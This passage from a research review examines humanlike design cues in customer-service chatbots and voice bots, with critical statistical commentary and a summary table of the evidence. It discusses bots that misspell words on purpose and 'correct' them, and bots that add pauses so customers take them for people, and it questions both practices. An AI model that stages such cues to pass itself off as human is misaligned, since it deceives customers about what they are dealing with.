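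Han advises companies to work out each customer's type from past conversations or the current one, and to express emotion only to those who will like it. That would be difficult to do well, because the researchers learned people's preferences from a questionnaire, while a company would have to guess them from a few lines about a problem such as a missing parcel.

It may also matter whether the bot expresses concern for the customer or only talks about its own feelings. Jirpongopas and colleagues summarise three online experiments in which trust and satisfaction rose when a bot recommending tourist attractions voiced concern for the user, for instance that a crowded museum might spoil the visit. Such concern gives the customer useful information, whereas "I'm delighted" is only about the bot. The experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since empathy reduced the harm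 done by anger while humanlike features didn't.

### Voice

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 outbound calls by a voice bot and found no voice that worked best for everyone.

| Feature of the voice | Result |
|---|---|
| Phrasing | Statements persuaded more customers than questions or rhetorical questions |
| Emotional tone | Gentle and stern voices both did better than a coquettish one |
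| Perceived age | No overall effect |
| Perceived gender | Mattered only in combination with the emotional tone |

To take an invented example, "This plan will lower your bill" is a statement, and "Wouldn't you like a lower bill?" is a rhetorical question. The choice between them has little to do with seeming human, because a flat mechanical voice can make statements too. The tone results don't show that warmth itself helps either, since a stern voice did better than a playful, wheedling one. In the truck-driver calls, fillers such as "um" made drivers more willing to take a load, but any of these voices could use them.

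The result for age is informative because the experiments were so large. If about a tenth of customers said yes, an experiment with 25,000 calls, split evenly between a younger and an older voice, could reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 percentage points. A company that wants one voice for all its customers is probably wasting its time if it spends weeks deciding how old that voice should sound.

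Jia and colleagues also found that the effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price tier, the level of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. They conclude that companies should keep a range of voices and match them to the situation. This is sensible, but the evidence for any particular match is weaker than for the overall results. Four features and four circumstances make at least 16 combinations, about one of which would look significant by chance.

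The gain from matching may also be small. Suppose 11% of women say yes to a gentle voice and 10% to a stern one, and men do the reverse. With equal numbers of men and women, 10.5% of customers say yes if everyone hears the same voice, and 11% if each customer hears the voice that works better for their gender. Reliably detecting that half-point gain takes about 61,000 calls per version, roughly as many in total as Jia and colleagues made in all five experiments.

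### Reply speed after a bot has failed

A quick reply is usually good service, but it can make people think they are talking to a machine. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations. A company gave the agents a tool that suggested replies, starting each agent on a different, randomly chosen date, so those still waiting for it served as a comparison.

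Agents with the tool replied 22% faster, and customers' messages were more positive by the end of the conversation. The exception was when a fully automated bot had already failed to help. If the human agent then replied very fast, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, whereas slower replies improved their mood.

The company randomised when agents got the tool, not how long customers waited, so the benefit of a slower reply is less certain than the benefit of the tool. Slower replies may have helped only because they were better. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that agents were 1.8 percentage points less likely to copy the tool's suggestions word for word when the bot had just failed to understand the customer. Some were presumably taking the time to write their own replies.

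If customers mistake fast employees for bots, telling them that a person has taken over seems better than making them wait. A message proposed in the appendices explains that the AI only offers suggestions to a human agent. First names at Southwest Airlines apparently also reassured people who doubted that the agent was human.

This finding doesn't support adding artificial delays to bots. The slower replies came from real people whom customers had mistaken for machines. A bot that pauses encourages customers to mistake it for a person, and pauses didn't help in either of the field experiments that tested them, at the clothing retailer and the women's health organisation.

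### Typing errors

A chatbot can also imitate a person by misspelling a word and correcting it in the next message. Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues tested this in laboratory and online experiments reported in *Imperfectly Human*. In a pilot study with 403 participants, only 18% could think of a situation where a typing error might be beneficial.

The researchers then built a scripted bot called Angela, which interviewed 385 people. For half of them, it typed "helo", corrected it with "*help", and later made and corrected one more error. On a seven-point scale of humanlikeness, Angela scored 3.99 with the corrected errors and 3.27 without them.

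The benefit comes from correcting the error. In another live experiment, an Angela-style bot scored 4.07 with corrected errors, 3.50 with uncorrected errors and 3.45 with no errors. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that people perceive a mind when somebody notices a mistake and cares enough to fix it. In an experiment with 815 people, a corrected error made an agent seem more human than a name, a gender or a photograph did.

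The effect depends on what people already know about the agent:

| What people knew about the agent | No error | Corrected error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 |
| It was a person | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 |
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 |

Disclosing that the agent is a chatbot removes about 60% of the gain. Bluvstein and colleagues see the remaining gain as good news for honest companies, which can disclose this and still make the chatbot seem more human. However, customers may not be charmed if they realise that the chatbot misspelled a word on purpose and only pretended to notice.

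The way researchers show people the error also seems to affect the result. A corrected error raised humanlikeness by 2.42 points when people saw a screenshot of a greeting, but by only 0.72 points in the live interview. The settings differed, but the gap is a reason to discount the many chatbot studies that rely on screenshots.

The benefit to a company is also unclear. People who saw a corrected error in a cellphone company's chat expected the agent to be more helpful, but people interviewed by an agent named Angela didn't rate it clearly higher on helpfulness (4.91 against 4.70, p = 0.17). The effect on people's willingness to share personal information was inconsistent. None of the participants were customers with a problem to solve, and somebody disputing a bill might see a misspelled greeting as careless.

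### Picture and wording

Few experiments separate the effects of a bot's picture and its wording, because companies usually choose the two together. Chen, Li and Ham (2024) did so in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, a laboratory-style experiment in which 248 people in China watched a video of a chatbot advising somebody with insomnia. The bot had either a cartoon person or a robot as its picture, and wrote in either a humanlike or a mechanical style. Participants then rated how willing they would be to tell it things such as their taste in music, health information and the length of their longest relationship.

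The humanlike style made people more willing to share information, partly because it made them feel more secure. The effect of the picture depended on the wording, and people were most willing to share when the two matched. Chen and colleagues explain this as another case of disappointed expectations, since people who see a human face expect a conversation that a mechanical script doesn't provide.

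The mechanical script was also rude. It opened with "This is a chatbot, and the conversation starts", answered a complaint about feeling upset with "Please enter a question", and ended with "Conversation closed". Some of the benefit of the humanlike style may therefore come from ordinary politeness, which a plain bot can have too.

Humanlike wording also did better than humanlike pictures in earlier work on a health website. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Sah and Peng (2015) found that humanlike language made people disclose more, while humanlike pictures made them disclose less. They found no sign that the language and pictures needed to match.

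The six-country experiment leads to a similar conclusion about matching. One bundle of cues covered the bot's presentation, such as a name, a human emoji, informal writing and varied reply speed. The other covered its sociability, such as empathy and friendly follow-up questions. Each bundle raised perceived humanlikeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and together they raised it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of the two effects. If mismatched cues had disappointed people, each bundle should have added less on its own. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of picture and wording, though, because the presentation bundle included informal writing.

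The portrait also added little humanlikeness in the camera experiments. A company that wants its bot to seem more human should therefore start with the wording, which costs little to change and is less likely to raise customers' expectations too high.

### Country

In the six-country experiment, people in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the most humanlike bot significantly more human than the least humanlike one. In Egypt, India and Japan the difference wasn't significant. The researchers' summary that humanlike design worked in all the countries they sampled is overstated.

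However, the results also don't show that the countries differ. The overall effect of 0.39 points is about a third of a standard deviation. With 100 people per version in each country, a single country's comparison would detect an effect of that size only about 60% of the time. Even if humanlike design worked equally well everywhere, only about four of the six countries would show a significant effect, and three did.

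People's initial views of the bot don't explain the pattern either. In the preliminary study, Brazil, Egypt and India were in a group of countries where people already saw the bot as quite human (3.98 out of 5 on average), while Germany, Japan and the United States were in a more sceptical group (3.29). High initial ratings that left little room for an increase might explain the weak results in Egypt and India, but not the clear result in Brazil or the weak one in Japan.

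Companies care whether humanlike cues change how people behave. Across all six countries, people sent more messages to the most humanlike bot, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That bot gained no advantage in the trust game, possibly because the researchers had told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which may have mattered more to them than a friendly name.

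Brazilians who used the humanlike versions were more inclined to use the bot again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who got the human name and informal style, without the added warmth, were less inclined to do either. The researchers suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines are quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. They may be right, but they made 108 comparisons (six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries), and we would expect about five to be significant by chance.

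A company that sells in both Brazil and Japan would do better to test its bot in each country than to rely on these differences. It also shouldn't put much weight on what people say they want. In the preliminary study, 76.2% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI, but making the AI more humanlike did not increase trust in the main experiment.

### The evidence for each cue

"Strength" in this table means how likely the result is to hold for real customers.

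| Cue | Evidence | Outcome | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | Field: Schanke and colleagues | Completed sales | Up | Weak, with 27 sales in all |
| Human name, casual wording and typing signs | Field: Schanke and colleagues | Completed sales | Up about 5 points in the repeat | Moderate to weak |
| Human name and portrait | Online: Crolic and colleagues | Satisfaction and opinion of the company | Down among angry customers, no clear change among calm ones | Moderate |
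| Enthusiastic rather than neutral tone | Field: Jirpongopas and colleagues | Subscriptions | No clear difference | Weak |
| Small talk | Scenarios: Dharmaputri and colleagues | Satisfaction | Down, and further down if irrelevant | Moderate |
| Positive emotion | Laboratory: Han and colleagues | Service ratings | None on average; up for some customers, down for others | Weak, and possibly out of date |
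| Fillers and interjections | Field: Xu and colleagues | Willingness to take a load | Up | Strong for truck drivers, unknown for complaints |
| Statements rather than questions | Field: Jia and colleagues | Persuasion by phone | Up | Strong |
| Perceived age of the voice | Field: Jia and colleagues | Persuasion by phone | No overall effect | Strong |
| Voice matched to customer and product | Field: Jia and colleagues | Persuasion by phone | Varies | Weak for any one match |
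| Delayed replies from a bot | Field: Schanke and colleagues; the women's health trial | Sales; finishing the conversation | None or down | Moderate |
| Slower human replies after a bot fails | Field: Zhang and Narayandas | Customers' mood | Up | Moderate, since waits weren't random |
| Corrected typing error | Laboratory and online: Bluvstein and colleagues | Perceived humanlikeness | Up, but less if the bot is disclosed | Strong for humanlikeness, unknown for satisfaction |
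| Humanlike wording | Video: Chen and colleagues | Willingness to share information | Up, most with a matching picture | Weak |
| Name, informal style and warmth together | Online, six countries: *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* | Messages sent; points entrusted | Messages up, trust unchanged | Moderate overall, weak for any one country |
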